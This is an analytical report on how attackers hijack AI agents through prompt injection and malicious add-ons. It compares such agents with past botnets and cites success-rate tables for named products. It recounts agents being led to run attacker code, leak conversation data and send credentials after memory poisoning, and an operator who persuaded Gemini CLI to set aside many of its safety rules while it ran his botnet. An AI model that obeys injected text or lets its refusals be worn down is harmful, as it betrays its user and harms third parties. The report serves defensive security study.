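Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed had been exposed. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund the credits used in the attack. OpenCode told affected users to replace their keys. It also linked the breach to distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers, but some critics thought the claim lacked evidence.

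When a company stores keys for many users, a thief can collect them all from one place. This risk was already clear from the 2025 theft of tokens from the Salesloft Drift chat agent. An attacker who instead relies on prompt injection must succeed with each agent separately.

### An experiment on nine products

The best evidence that an attacker could hijack many users' agents at once is an experiment published in July 2026. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding tools and three personal assistants on routine requests. In many trials, the agent fetched the wrong resource, one that an attacker could own, and then followed the instructions in it.

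The researchers counted two kinds of successful attack, those in which the agent ran the attacker's code on the computer and those in which it misused its own tools, for example by leaking information from the conversation. They ran each test 20 times on the coding tools and 10 times on the assistants.

| Product | Model | Misused its tools | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed | 25% |
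| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 20% | not listed |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | not listed | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 35% | 20% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | not listed | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | not listed | 45% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | not listed | 65% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 100% | 40% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 80% |
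| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The attack succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of trials on coding tools and 40 to 100 percent on personal assistants. Across all trials, the coding tools fetched the wrong resource in 89 of 160 and carried out its instructions in 55, so 34 attacks failed after the fetch. The personal assistants fetched it in 96 of 100 trials and carried out the instructions in 90.

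The tasks may explain part of this difference. The assistants were installing add-ons, and an agent normally has to follow an add-on's instructions to use it. The coding tools were fetching other people's code, which they can do without following any text included with it.

The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. An attack that works three-quarters of the time would still have about a 5.6 percent chance of succeeding in all ten trials. The 40 percent result for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex is even less certain, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 12 and 74 percent. The tests of coding tools also centered on one case-study target, so their results don't measure the risk of an average request.

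OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. These may resist the attack better, but the results are no particular reason to expect it. The assistants did worse than the coding tools even though they mostly ran on more recent models, but their tasks differed, so this is a poor comparison. Spira and colleagues told the makers about the problem before publishing, so some of the products may also have changed.

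The researchers showed that an agent could be made to run an attacker's code on its user's computer. They inferred that someone could do this on many computers and control them together, but they did not build such a botnet. Press coverage kept that qualification but gave it less prominence. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, continued with a warning of "new massive botnets".

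The inference is reasonable, because an attacker who can run code on a computer can install ordinary bot software there. But a botnet built this way would grow more slowly at first than a worm. Code Red spread exponentially because each infected server scanned for others to infect. With this method, each new victim has to make a request that goes wrong, so doubling the number of victims takes about twice as many requests. A marketplace that removed the harmful resource would also stop new infections from it, though machines already infected would stay infected.

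Attacks that pass from one agent to the next would not have that limit. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials in an isolated laboratory.

### Agents that attackers run themselves

A criminal has already used an AI agent to run a botnet, but the bots were ordinary office computers, not AI agents. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking man, known online as bandcampro, who controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and could access its patient database. He gave orders in Russian to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which wrote the software and sent commands to the bots. Trend Micro obtained more than 200 logs of his sessions from March 19 to April 21, 2026.

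On March 23 he asked the agent to move the botnet to a new server, and six minutes later the server was running. But when he came back from a break, no bots had connected, because the old server was still taking some of the traffic. The agent found the cause, he shut the old server down, and all the bots reconnected. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, which is still fast for someone who wrote none of the code and did none of the troubleshooting himself.

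Over the month, he wrote 11 percent of the text in the logs and the agent wrote the rest. He had persuaded it to set aside many, but not all, of its safety rules. It refused when he asked for a tool that would spread by itself to as many machines as possible. When he could not get around a refusal, he generally moved on to something else.

Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but achieve less when an operator can rebuild this quickly. This fits earlier seizures, where the time gained depended on how fast the operator could recover. But the case is a limited test, because the operator was moving eight bots that he still controlled and nobody was trying to stop him. An operator who has lost the command channel can set up a new server in minutes and still have no way to tell the bots where it is.

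Others have run larger operations. Acronis investigated one person who connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools and directed them through messaging apps. The activity involved government and emergency-service systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, and it included collecting telephone data in Mexico. In another case, a criminal seeking money used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026) describes a wider shift among attackers from asking chatbots for help to running groups of agents.

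None of these people had to hijack someone else's agent. An agent is cheap to set up, and an attacker's own copy has no user who might notice what it is doing. Attackers therefore have little reason to hijack agents for computing power, which was mainly what Mirai used cameras for. They would hijack an agent mainly to use its user's accounts and act in the user's name.

### What makers have changed

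The best-documented changes concern how agents and related software reach their users. Cline revoked the stolen credential on the day of the attack and released a clean version. It then switched to a publishing method that doesn't depend on a stored token, leaving no long-lasting credential to steal. After the Nx attack, npm made similar changes for all Nx packages and required all their maintainers to use two-factor authentication.

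These measures make it harder for an outsider to publish a false version of a trusted product, but they do nothing about an add-on that its own author made malicious. Zhang and colleagues found that anyone could publish an add-on in OpenClaw's marketplace after an automated malware scan, with no mandatory human review of the code and no testing of how the add-on behaved. A scan can recognize known malicious programs, but it is poorly suited to catching an add-on whose only harmful part is a paragraph of instructions.

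Zhang and colleagues also examined OpenClaw's default settings, under which the software carried out any tool request the model made without a second check. Users could turn on approval lists, limits on which files the agent may open, and a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. The sandbox stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests. Yet none of the deployments whose public settings they examined had the controls turned on that would have broken the chain of infection.

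People who publish their settings may not be typical users, and the tests used a version of OpenClaw from March 2026, so the defaults may have changed since. The result still resembles what happened with Mirai's factory logins, where owners often had a safer setting available but kept the one that came with the device.

There are reasonable objections to turning everything on. People choose an agent to avoid approving each step, and a sandboxed agent can't easily work with the files on its user's computer. If the software asks for approval too often, many users will start agreeing without reading. But these objections are stronger against constant approval requests than against a sandbox, which needs no attention once it is in place. A maker could turn on the sandbox by default and let users open particular folders to the agent as needed.

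Safer defaults, like security fixes, reach every user at once only where one company hosts the agents. OpenClaw's developers can release safer defaults, but users who have chosen looser settings may keep them after installing the update.

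## What an attacker gains from a hijacked agent

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains access to its user's accounts and to whatever the agent has stored about that person. The agent's own internet connection and processor add little that criminals can't already get from hijacked cameras and TV boxes.

The comparison below assumes a personal agent that can read and send its user's mail, open files and make payments, though many agents can do less.

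| Property | Hijacked camera | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | The main attraction, because thousands of cameras together can flood a target | Modest if it runs at home; if a company hosts it, the company can limit its traffic |
| Network address | A home address, which criminals can rent out as a proxy | A home address or a data center's, depending on where the agent runs |
| Computing power | Very little | Use of an AI model that someone else pays for, and sometimes the user's computer |
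| Authority in accounts | Usually none | Whatever the user has granted |
| Knowledge of the owner | Pictures of a room or a street | Mail, files, past conversations, and notes on habits and contacts |
| Reliability | Carries out a simple order almost every time | May refuse, misunderstand or fail partway |
| Running cost | The owner pays slightly more for electricity and bandwidth | The user or the agent maker pays for each call to the model |
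| Command channel | A server, domain name or peer-to-peer network that the bots must contact | Possibly only the mail and web pages the agent reads anyway |
| Who can see the activity | The internet provider and the target, but seldom the owner | The model provider, the agent maker, the services where the agent acts, and a user who checks |

### Illustration: 17,000 cameras and 17,000 agents

Some attacks by the four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026 reached about 30 terabits per second, and the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department. If three million devices shared that traffic equally, each would send 10 megabits per second:

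30 terabits ÷ 3,000,000 = 10 megabits

Now take 17,000 machines, roughly the number of people behind the agent accounts on Moltbook:

17,000 × 10 megabits = 0.17 terabits

These machines would add less than 1 percent to the record attack, but the same number of agents could have access to the mail, files and payments of 17,000 people.

The calculation is greatly simplified. The three million devices belonged to four botnets, and a single attack may have used only one of them. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) attributes an attack of 29.7 terabits per second to Aisuru alone. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimates that Aisuru had infected 1 to 4 million machines. That is an average of 7 to 30 megabits per second per machine, so 17,000 machines would send 0.13 to 0.5 terabits per second. An equal split is unrealistic, however, because Aisuru also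 included virtual machines in public clouds, which can probably send far more than a camera.

The Moltbook side of the comparison is an upper bound. Some of the agents had no access to email, and many probably couldn't make payments. To reach that bound, one attacker would also have to hijack all 17,000, which nobody is known to have done.

An attack of 0.17 terabits (170 gigabits) per second would still do serious damage. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from such attacks, says 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centers offline.

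### Bandwidth is cheap

Attackers have little need for agents' bandwidth. In the third quarter of 2026, 98 percent of the basic traffic floods that Cloudflare (2026) blocked stayed under 1 gigabit per second. A hundred hijacked cameras could produce that much traffic if each sent 10 megabits per second.

It isn't clear that police have made large attacks harder to mount, either. Cloudflare's count of attacks above 1 terabit per second rose more than sixfold to 805 in the second quarter, immediately after the March takedowns. It fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare suggests that the takedowns may be part of the reason.

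Access to accounts is worth much more to an attacker than the ability to launch denial-of-service attacks. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) estimated that 30,000 bots could bring in about $26,000 a month from denial-of-service attacks, or 87 cents per bot, and $18.8 million a month from bank fraud, or $627 per bot.

These estimates are rough, because they combine case studies of unrelated crimes. The fraud figure comes from a single, atypical campaign that took $47 million in two and a half months. Even if that figure is a hundred times too high for an ordinary botnet, bank fraud would still bring in about seven times as much per bot.

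Ordinary infected computers were also cheap. Putman and colleagues cite prices of $7 to $180 per thousand infections from around 2011, so an attacker who only wants machines has little reason to hijack agents.

Computing power is a partial exception, because criminals do want free use of AI models. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* describes an operation that looked for unprotected AI systems and resold access to them. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a decoy AI server received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23 percent were attempts to find AI capabilities or exploit models and agents, and there were 175 active attempts to hijack the model in the last week alone. But these attackers targeted servers that anyone could reach. As long as such servers are plentiful, hijacking a stranger's personal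 agent is a roundabout way to get a model.

### What Torpig stole in ten days

Botnets harvested credentials long before people used AI agents. Torpig infected Windows computers through compromised websites and collected passwords, card numbers and the contents of web forms. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova et al., 2009) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara controlled it for ten days in early 2009.

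Like Conficker, Torpig calculated the domain names its bots would contact to get commands. Its operators had not registered the names for the coming weeks, so the researchers bought some of them. Unlike Conficker's bots, Torpig's could not reliably verify that a server was genuine. Every 20 minutes they sent the data they had stolen to the researchers, who stored it in encrypted form and worked with internet providers and the FBI to notify victims. The operators ended the takeover by updating the bots through a second piece of malware that the researchers did not control.

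The researchers counted 182,800 infected machines, which had contacted them from more than 1.2 million internet addresses. They received:

- 297,962 different pairs of usernames and passwords, from 52,540 machines
- logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, including 1,770 at PayPal
- 1,660 credit and debit card numbers

Stone-Gross and colleagues used black-market prices published by Symantec to value the financial data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range is wide because a stolen bank account might sell for $10 or for $1,000. Bank accounts made up nearly all of the value, as the cards were worth at most about $40,000 in total.

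Torpig's operators could also have used its machines for flooding. The researchers estimated that the machines on home broadband could together send about 17 gigabits per second. But the operators had designed Torpig mainly to steal financial information, so they evidently saw the same difference in value between theft and flooding that Putman and colleagues later estimated.

About 38 percent of the stolen financial logins came from passwords saved in the browser, so software that stored credentials for its user's convenience, as an agent does, was already a good target. One victim's computer yielded 30 card numbers because its owner worked from home for a call center and was entering customers' payments. A hijacked agent could likewise expose people who have never used an agent, since their messages and documents are in its user's mailbox.

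Torpig collected far more data than its operators could easily use. Fewer than a third of the infected machines yielded a username and password during the ten days, and someone then had to sell each account or work out how to take money from it. An AI agent could do some of that work, though opinions about hijacked agents begin to differ on this point.

### Ordinary credential theft or something new

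One view is that hijacking agents is ordinary credential theft by a new route. Security specialists have long known of the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) classifies agents that exceed their users' intentions as confused deputies.

The recorded crimes mostly support this view, since the Nx attack and the OpenCode breach did their lasting damage through stolen credentials. Even Spira and colleagues, who warn of botnets built through agents, expect attackers to use the computers for ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks.

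The other view is that a hijacked agent also gives the attacker judgment, context and permission to act. *ASTELD* (2026), a system for classifying agents, describes the danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to outsiders' content, and the ability to send things or act elsewhere. When an agent has all three, an outsider can use prompt injection to get around authorization without obtaining a password. Tran argues that manipulating such an agent can achieve what used to require a sophisticated break-in.

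A hijacked agent's judgment is the weakest part of this case, because attackers can get judgment from agents of their own, like those behind the credential thefts that The Hacker News reported. A thief with a stolen mailbox token could have their own agent read the mail and pick out what is valuable, and would also choose its model and instructions.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, shows that an agent's stored notes can include its owner's habits and trusted contacts. A thief with the owner's mailbox password might learn much of this anyway, but could not use the password to change the agent's notes. In one of the paper's case studies, a false entry in the owner's profile led the agent to send credentials to a destination the attacker controlled. The agent still treated the upload as sensitive, but it treated the destination as approved. In another case study,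 a false memory made unauthorized refunds look routine.

An attacker can also use an agent to influence its user. Tran cites Microsoft researchers who documented prompt injections intended to make an AI assistant keep recommending a particular company. If this works, users willingly spend their own money, and nobody has stolen a credential or misused an account.

The strongest part of the case is that a hijacked agent already has permission to act. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on shared supercomputers, argues that login checks can stop a malicious agent but not a hijacked one, because the hijacked agent has a real user's credentials. Its activity also looks like the user's normal work, so software that looks for unusual behavior may miss it. This is an argument about how such systems work, and the attacker's advantage may be smaller with a household agent that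 suddenly emails a thousand strangers. Still, the hijacked agent uses its token from the usual place, whereas a mail service might notice a stolen token being used from an unfamiliar country.

Some access also can't easily be copied. For example, if a dot's model never sees a saved password, misleading text can't make the model reveal it, so an outsider who wants to use that account may have to work through the agent. Better protection of credentials could therefore make hijacking more attractive relative to theft, though it would still reduce the total harm if theft is the easier crime.

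At work, agents may have even more authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists what a company needs to protect when it uses them, including customer records, cloud resources, and irreversible actions such as transfers and deletions. The list also includes the audit trail, the record of who did what. An attacker who could alter it might be able to hide their other actions.

Even the misuse of permission has a precedent in Torpig, which inserted false forms into banks' real web pages in the victim's own browser, where the address and security padlock looked correct. But its operators first had to get malicious software onto the computer, whereas a prompt injection may need only text. On present evidence, the first view better describes what criminals have done. As the second view holds, though, agents give attackers a new way in and a new way to mislead users through an assistant they trust.

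### Orders without a server

Bots in a botnet have to contact something to receive commands, which let the researchers take over Torpig. A hijacked agent may need no such connection. Its instructions can arrive in the ordinary emails or web pages it reads while working, and in that case there is no server to seize. Deleting one harmful message or page doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and blocking all mail would make the agent useless.

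This is also a poor command channel in some respects. The attacker may not know which agents have read the instructions, whether they obeyed, or what they are doing now. A Torpig bot reported every 20 minutes, while a misled agent might complete one task and never follow the attacker's instructions again. An attacker who wants to steal information must also receive it somewhere, and defenders may be able to block or trace that destination. An attacker who wants lasting control can use the agent to install ordinary bot software, but that software needs a command channel, which defenders can look for.

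### What limits the attacker

A hijacked camera sends traffic when its malware triggers it, but an agent's model may refuse, misunderstand the instruction or lose track of a long task. In the experiment by Spira and colleagues, some products often fetched the attacker's material but didn't carry out its instructions.

Failures matter more when a crime takes several steps. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it would complete a five-step task about 59 percent of the time and a ten-step task about 35 percent. A failed attempt may also leave evidence, such as a half-written message in the drafts folder.

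An attacker with thousands of hijacked agents can tolerate many failures if a few successes are profitable. Failures are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants one particular person's account or needs many agents to act together. Better models could make agents more resistant to outsiders' instructions, but also more capable of completing a harmful task when that resistance fails.

The cost of running the agent is a weaker limit on the attacker, because the victim or the agent maker usually pays it. It helps defenders mainly when it stops the activity or draws attention to it. A subscription may have a usage limit, and a user charged for each call may notice an unexpected bill, as some victims of the OpenCode breach did. An attacker who makes only a few valuable requests would probably not reach the limit or add enough to the bill for the user to notice.

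Agents can leave unusually detailed records. When a company hosts the model, every email or web page that the agent sends to the model passes through that company's systems, along with the model's responses. The company's policies and customer agreements determine how much of this it keeps and for how long.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing harmful agents by planting markers in material they read. A website under attack could return text containing a unique marker, and a company that found the marker in its records could identify the account behind the agent. This suits agents that attackers run themselves. The account behind a hijacked agent belongs to the victim, so tracing it would help warn that person but wouldn't identify the attacker.

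The model provider can also refuse an agent's calls, much as Anthropic and Google blocked exposed keys after the OpenCode breach. Nobody had that kind of control over all of Mirai's cameras. But the provider first has to recognize the misuse, and blocking the agent also stops its user's legitimate tasks. When the agent's model runs on a private machine, as with the exposed copies of Ollama that Sysdig mentions, there may be no provider to block it.

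### One flaw in many agents

Agents in a fleet can share weaknesses in their software, their model or the marketplace that supplies their add-ons, just as cameras can share a factory password.

A software flaw is the closest equivalent to Mirai's passwords, since an attacker can usually exploit it the same way on every copy with the vulnerable version and settings. *ASTELD* describes serious flaws that researchers found in OpenClaw in early 2026, including one rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Each copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

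A weakness in the model is less predictable, because the same text may mislead one agent and fail on another whose user has given it different instructions, memories and permissions. But a low success rate can still produce many victims. If harmful text reached the agents of 3 million people, about the number who use Meta's Muse each week, and misled one in a thousand, the attacker would have 3,000 hijacked agents. The product's own filters might stop the text before it reached that many agents.

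Changing products doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment by Spira and colleagues, models from different companies often made the same mistakes. Two agents with different names may also call the same model, so a household that uses both has less protection than it might think.

A shared marketplace can spread harm even when the agent software has no flaw. *ASTELD* reports that Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace and found that 341, about 12 percent, were malicious. Later reports raised the count to 1,184 as the investigation widened. The share of users who installed a malicious add-on could be higher or lower than 12 percent, because popular add-ons have far more users than obscure ones.

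Making every agent different would limit how many agents one flaw could affect, but it would leave defenders with many versions to test and repair. A uniform fleet on a company's own servers is easier to fix if the company finds the flaw before an attacker has used it widely. But someone who broke into the system that updates the agents could change them all as quickly as the company could.

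## Messages and calls made in the user's name

A hijacked agent that can send email can write to all the user's contacts from the user's real address. The earlier botnets Koobface and Emotet exploited people's trust in messages from friends and colleagues. Studies of hijacked accounts give some idea of how well such messages work.

### Koobface's links from friends

Koobface appeared in late 2008 and spread through Facebook, Twitter and similar sites. A user received a link that seemed to come from a friend. It led to a fake video page, which prompted the user to install an update. The update was Koobface, which then sent links to that user's friends. Villeneuve (2010) reported in *Koobface* that the operators earned more than $2 million in a year from click fraud and from payments for installing other software.

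In *The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware*, Thomas and Nicol say they believe Koobface never stole passwords. It used the browser cookies that kept its victims signed in. An outsider could use the cookies of an agent that stays signed in to websites in the same way.

For a month in early 2010, Thomas and Nicol ran a program that imitated a Koobface bot. They found 247 hijacked Twitter accounts, which had sent malicious links to about 13,000 friends. They also examined 942 fake Facebook accounts that Koobface had created, whose links had drawn about 157,000 clicks. Most of the fake accounts' 200,000 friends were presumably strangers. The clicks show that people follow links even from invented friends, but not how much more often they follow links from real ones.

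The social networks checked links against lists of known malicious sites, but these lists were too slow. The best list that Thomas and Nicol tested caught 27 percent of Koobface's sites and took four days on average to do so. In a sample of the Facebook links, 81 percent of clicks came within two days.

### Emotet's replies in stolen conversations

Kryptos Logic's *Emotet Awakens With New Campaign of Mass Email Exfiltration* (2018) reports that the Emotet botnet began copying up to 180 days of its victims' email in October 2018. Trend Micro's *Further Emotet Evolution* describes how the botnet's operators were sending new replies in old email conversations by 2019.

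*Case Study*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows one such reply on September 3, 2020. A person received an ordinary email at 15:35, and Emotet infected their computer at 16:31. Three minutes later the malware sent a copy of the email to its operators. At 18:22 the other person in the conversation received a reply with a malicious Word document attached.

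Emotet had stolen the conversation and sent the reply under the victim's name, but not from the victim's account. The reply's headers pointed to a machine in Brazil. CISA's *AA20-280A* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also describes these replies as using a spoofed identity. Mail services could look for the faked sender. An outsider who controls a victim's agent has both the conversation and the real account, so there is no faked sender to detect.

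### Why sender checks miss these messages

Mail services check senders using standards such as SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending service adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible sender address, and lets the domain's owner specify what the receiving service should do if it doesn't.

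These checks can stop someone from faking a friend's address. They are weaker against a message that shows the friend's name with an unrelated address, because that address may pass the checks for its own domain. A message that an outsider sends through the friend's real account should pass every check, because the address is real.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Ho, Cidon and colleagues studied phishing emails that attackers sent from hijacked work accounts. If an email passed SPF or DKIM, they took that as evidence that it came from the employee's real account and not from an outsider faking the address.

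### How much a known name helps

The most direct measurement dates from April 2005, when Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent Indiana University students an email linking to a page that asked for their university password (*Social Phishing*, 2005). Of the 487 students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 72 percent entered a valid password, compared with 16 percent of the 94 who got the same message from a stranger with a university address.

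Because of a programming error, 260 students received a message that was addressed to someone else and seemed to have originated with the students themselves. The attack still succeeded on 53 percent of them.

The participants were 18 to 24 years old, and people have had two decades of warnings about phishing since the study, so the percentages could be quite different today. The researchers forged the friends' addresses, and current checks might block such messages. But the students who entered their passwords evidently didn't notice the forgery, so there is little reason to think messages from the friends' real accounts would have persuaded fewer of them.

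Ho and colleagues found 1,902 phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organizations in 2018. In a random sample of organizations, 14 percent had at least one such incident within seven months. Only 7 percent of the attacks used messages tailored to the recipients. Most relied on a generic pretext, such as a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, so the attackers mainly exploited the sender's name and made little use of the mailbox's contents.

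Ho and colleagues estimate that more than 11 percent of the attackers took over at least one more employee's account. For this kind of attack to keep spreading by itself, each hijacked account must lead to at least one more on average. At an 11 percent success rate, successful attackers would need to gain about nine accounts each (1 ÷ 0.11). The estimate doesn't include the average number they gained, and the study may have missed quiet attacks. Still, the low success rate suggests that many such outbreaks die out unless the attacker keeps starting new ones.

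### What happened to victims' contacts

In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), Bursztein, Benko and colleagues studied criminals who exploited hijacked Google accounts by hand between 2011 and 2014. These hijackings were rare, at about nine a day per million active users. Hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, largely by searching the mail for terms such as "wire transfer". If they decided it was, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it.

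The hijackers' most common method was to ask the account owner's contacts for an emergency loan, often with a story about a mugging abroad. On the day of a suspected hijacking, accounts sent only 25 percent more messages than the day before, but to more than seven times as many people.

Google's researchers also compared 3,000 people on victims' contact lists with 3,000 random active users. Over the next 60 days, hijackings were 36 times as common among the contacts. The exact ratio is uncertain because the random group probably had very few cases. At nine hijackings a day per million users, the expected number is

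3,000 × 60 × 9 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.6

A ratio of 36 would then mean that about 58 of the contacts, or 2 percent, were hijacked. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the hijackers' messages may not explain all of it. Contacts often resemble the victim. For example, they may use the same university mail service with the same poor spam filter.

The time each account took limited how many these criminals could exploit. Spending 20 minutes on each of 17,000 accounts would take one person about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. An AI agent could search many mailboxes at once and write a different message to each contact.

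*Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 8.7 billion tweets from January to October 2013 and identified almost 14 million hijacked Twitter accounts. In 88 percent of the hijacking outbreaks, some of the victims were connected to each other on Twitter. A user who followed one hijacked account had about a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a victim of the same outbreak, compared with about 1 percent for a user who followed 20.

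Thomas and colleagues conclude that outbreaks become more contagious as more of a user's contacts fall victim. The user's total risk rose, but each additional hijacked contact seems to have added less than the first. If each had independently added a 0.1 percent risk, 20 of them would have produced a total risk of about 2 percent (1 − 0.999^20).

These outbreaks spread much more slowly than worms such as Code Red, because a person has to see a message before acting on it. Only 30 percent of victims appeared on the first day. Agents that read mail as soon as it arrives would remove much of that delay and leave defenders less time to respond.

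About 70 percent of the spam tweets from hijacked accounts came through third-party apps that held OAuth tokens, as many agents do. The researchers couldn't tell whether the victims or the criminals had approved those apps.

The account owners seem to have suffered too. After the hijacking, 57 percent lost followers, compared with 18 percent of random users, and 21 percent never tweeted again, compared with 3 percent. Hijacked users had been less active to begin with, so the hijacking may not fully explain why some stopped tweeting.

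### Three kinds of AI phone call

Phone calls are also a problem because people often treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, though an attacker may not need to imitate anyone.

| Caller | What the attacker needs | Would it help to notice that the voice is artificial? |
|---|---|---|
| AI using a clone of a known person's voice | A recording of the person | Yes, because the call depends on the listener believing that the person is speaking |
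| Attacker's AI using a generic voice | A believable story, such as a call from a bank | Only if the listener expects a human caller |
| User's own calling agent, hijacked | Control of what the agent does | No, because the real agent also sounds artificial |

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The number of calls doesn't show how many people believed the message or stayed home because of it.

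That attacker set up the calls himself, without hijacking anyone's agent. A call from a hijacked agent would be harder for the listener to detect. Suppose the agent that rebooked a trip can also phone hotels for its user, and text written by an outsider leads it to cancel a reservation. The hotel clerk hears the usual assistant, calling through the usual service and giving the correct booking number. Even if the clerk knew the voice was AI, they would have no reason to refuse.

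### Can listeners recognize a cloned voice?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool, then had 304 people listen to pairs of short clips and decide whether the same person was speaking in both. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested 1,290 listeners, using a newer cloning tool and the voices of 100 public figures.

| Pair of clips | Judged the same person, Barrington and colleagues | Judged the same person, Tang and Groh |
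|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 figures are for the median listener and the 2026 figures combine all responses. Tang and Groh also took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different, so the lower figure of 59 percent doesn't mean that cloning got worse. In both tests, listeners accepted a clone roughly 85 percent as often as they accepted a second real recording.

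People also have trouble hearing whether a voice is artificial. In another experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners identified 61 percent of clones as AI and 67 percent of real voices as real. Guessing would give 50 percent. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and its participants did worse than chance. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate, and they often mistook real people for AI.

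Technical experience and brief training don't seem to help people much in recognizing AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which people who worked with information technology did no better than others, and older participants were easier to fool. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't improve their answers.

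These experiments mostly used unfamiliar voices, which is their main limitation. In Tang and Groh's test, the listener failed to identify the speaker in 78 percent of judgments. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that a clone that fools strangers may not fool the speaker's friends or partner, who know the voice very well. But a parent who gets a frightening call over a poor connection does not listen as carefully as a paid volunteer.

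These experiments also measured whether people recognized AI voices, not whether they would do what a caller asked. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may still refuse to send money, and people may comply with a caller they know is an AI because they are used to automated calls from pharmacies and banks. The recognition rates therefore don't measure how many people would fall for a scam.

Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice-recognition system would probably accept clones of its customers' voices, including some that a human listener would reject.

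### Checking who is calling

In the United States, phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to reduce calls from faked numbers. The company where a call begins attaches a signed statement rating the caller's right to use the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. The highest rating means the first company knows the customer and knows the customer may use that number. The rating doesn't cover who is speaking or what they want, so a hijacked agent calling through its user's normal service could receive the same rating as it did before it was hijacked.

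The system also depends on the first company rating calls accurately. The fake Biden calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair, yet Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, gave them the highest rating. Lingo later paid a $1 million fine.

AI callers could also be required to identify themselves. Honest companies can build such an announcement into their products, but attackers who run their own software can leave it out. A hijacked agent would probably still play the announcement, and it would be true. A hotel clerk, for example, would hear that an AI assistant was calling for a guest, which might make the call more convincing.

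An email label would be harder to remove if the mail service added it. When an agent uses a token, the service can identify the software that sent the message, just as Twitter recorded which app posted each tweet. The service could then show recipients that an agent wrote to them. Most labeled messages would be genuine, though, so the label would be a reason to be careful but not enough reason to reject a message. An agent that signs in through a browser might look like the user and get no label.

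The best way to check an unusual request is to contact the supposed sender at a phone number the recipient already has. The criminals in Google's study evidently feared this, because their emails often claimed that the sender's phone had been stolen. Replying to the message is much less reliable. In 26 percent of a sample of hijacked accounts from 2012, the hijacker had changed the reply address. Ho and colleagues describe an attacker who answered when the victim's coworkers asked whether an email was genuine, then deleted the evidence from the victim's mailbox.

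Calling back fails if the attacker controls the phone line, for example after persuading the phone company to move the number to another device. It can also fail if the person's agent answers calls or texts for them, because a friend who asks "Did you really send this?" may get a reply from the hijacked agent. The friend needs to reach the person through a channel the agent can't use.

Nobody will do this for every message, so it makes sense mainly for requests involving money, passwords or new payment details. Families and small offices can also agree on a word to use in an emergency. They should agree on it in person, because an agent that reads the user's mail and notes could find it if it were written down.

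## Detecting hijacked agents

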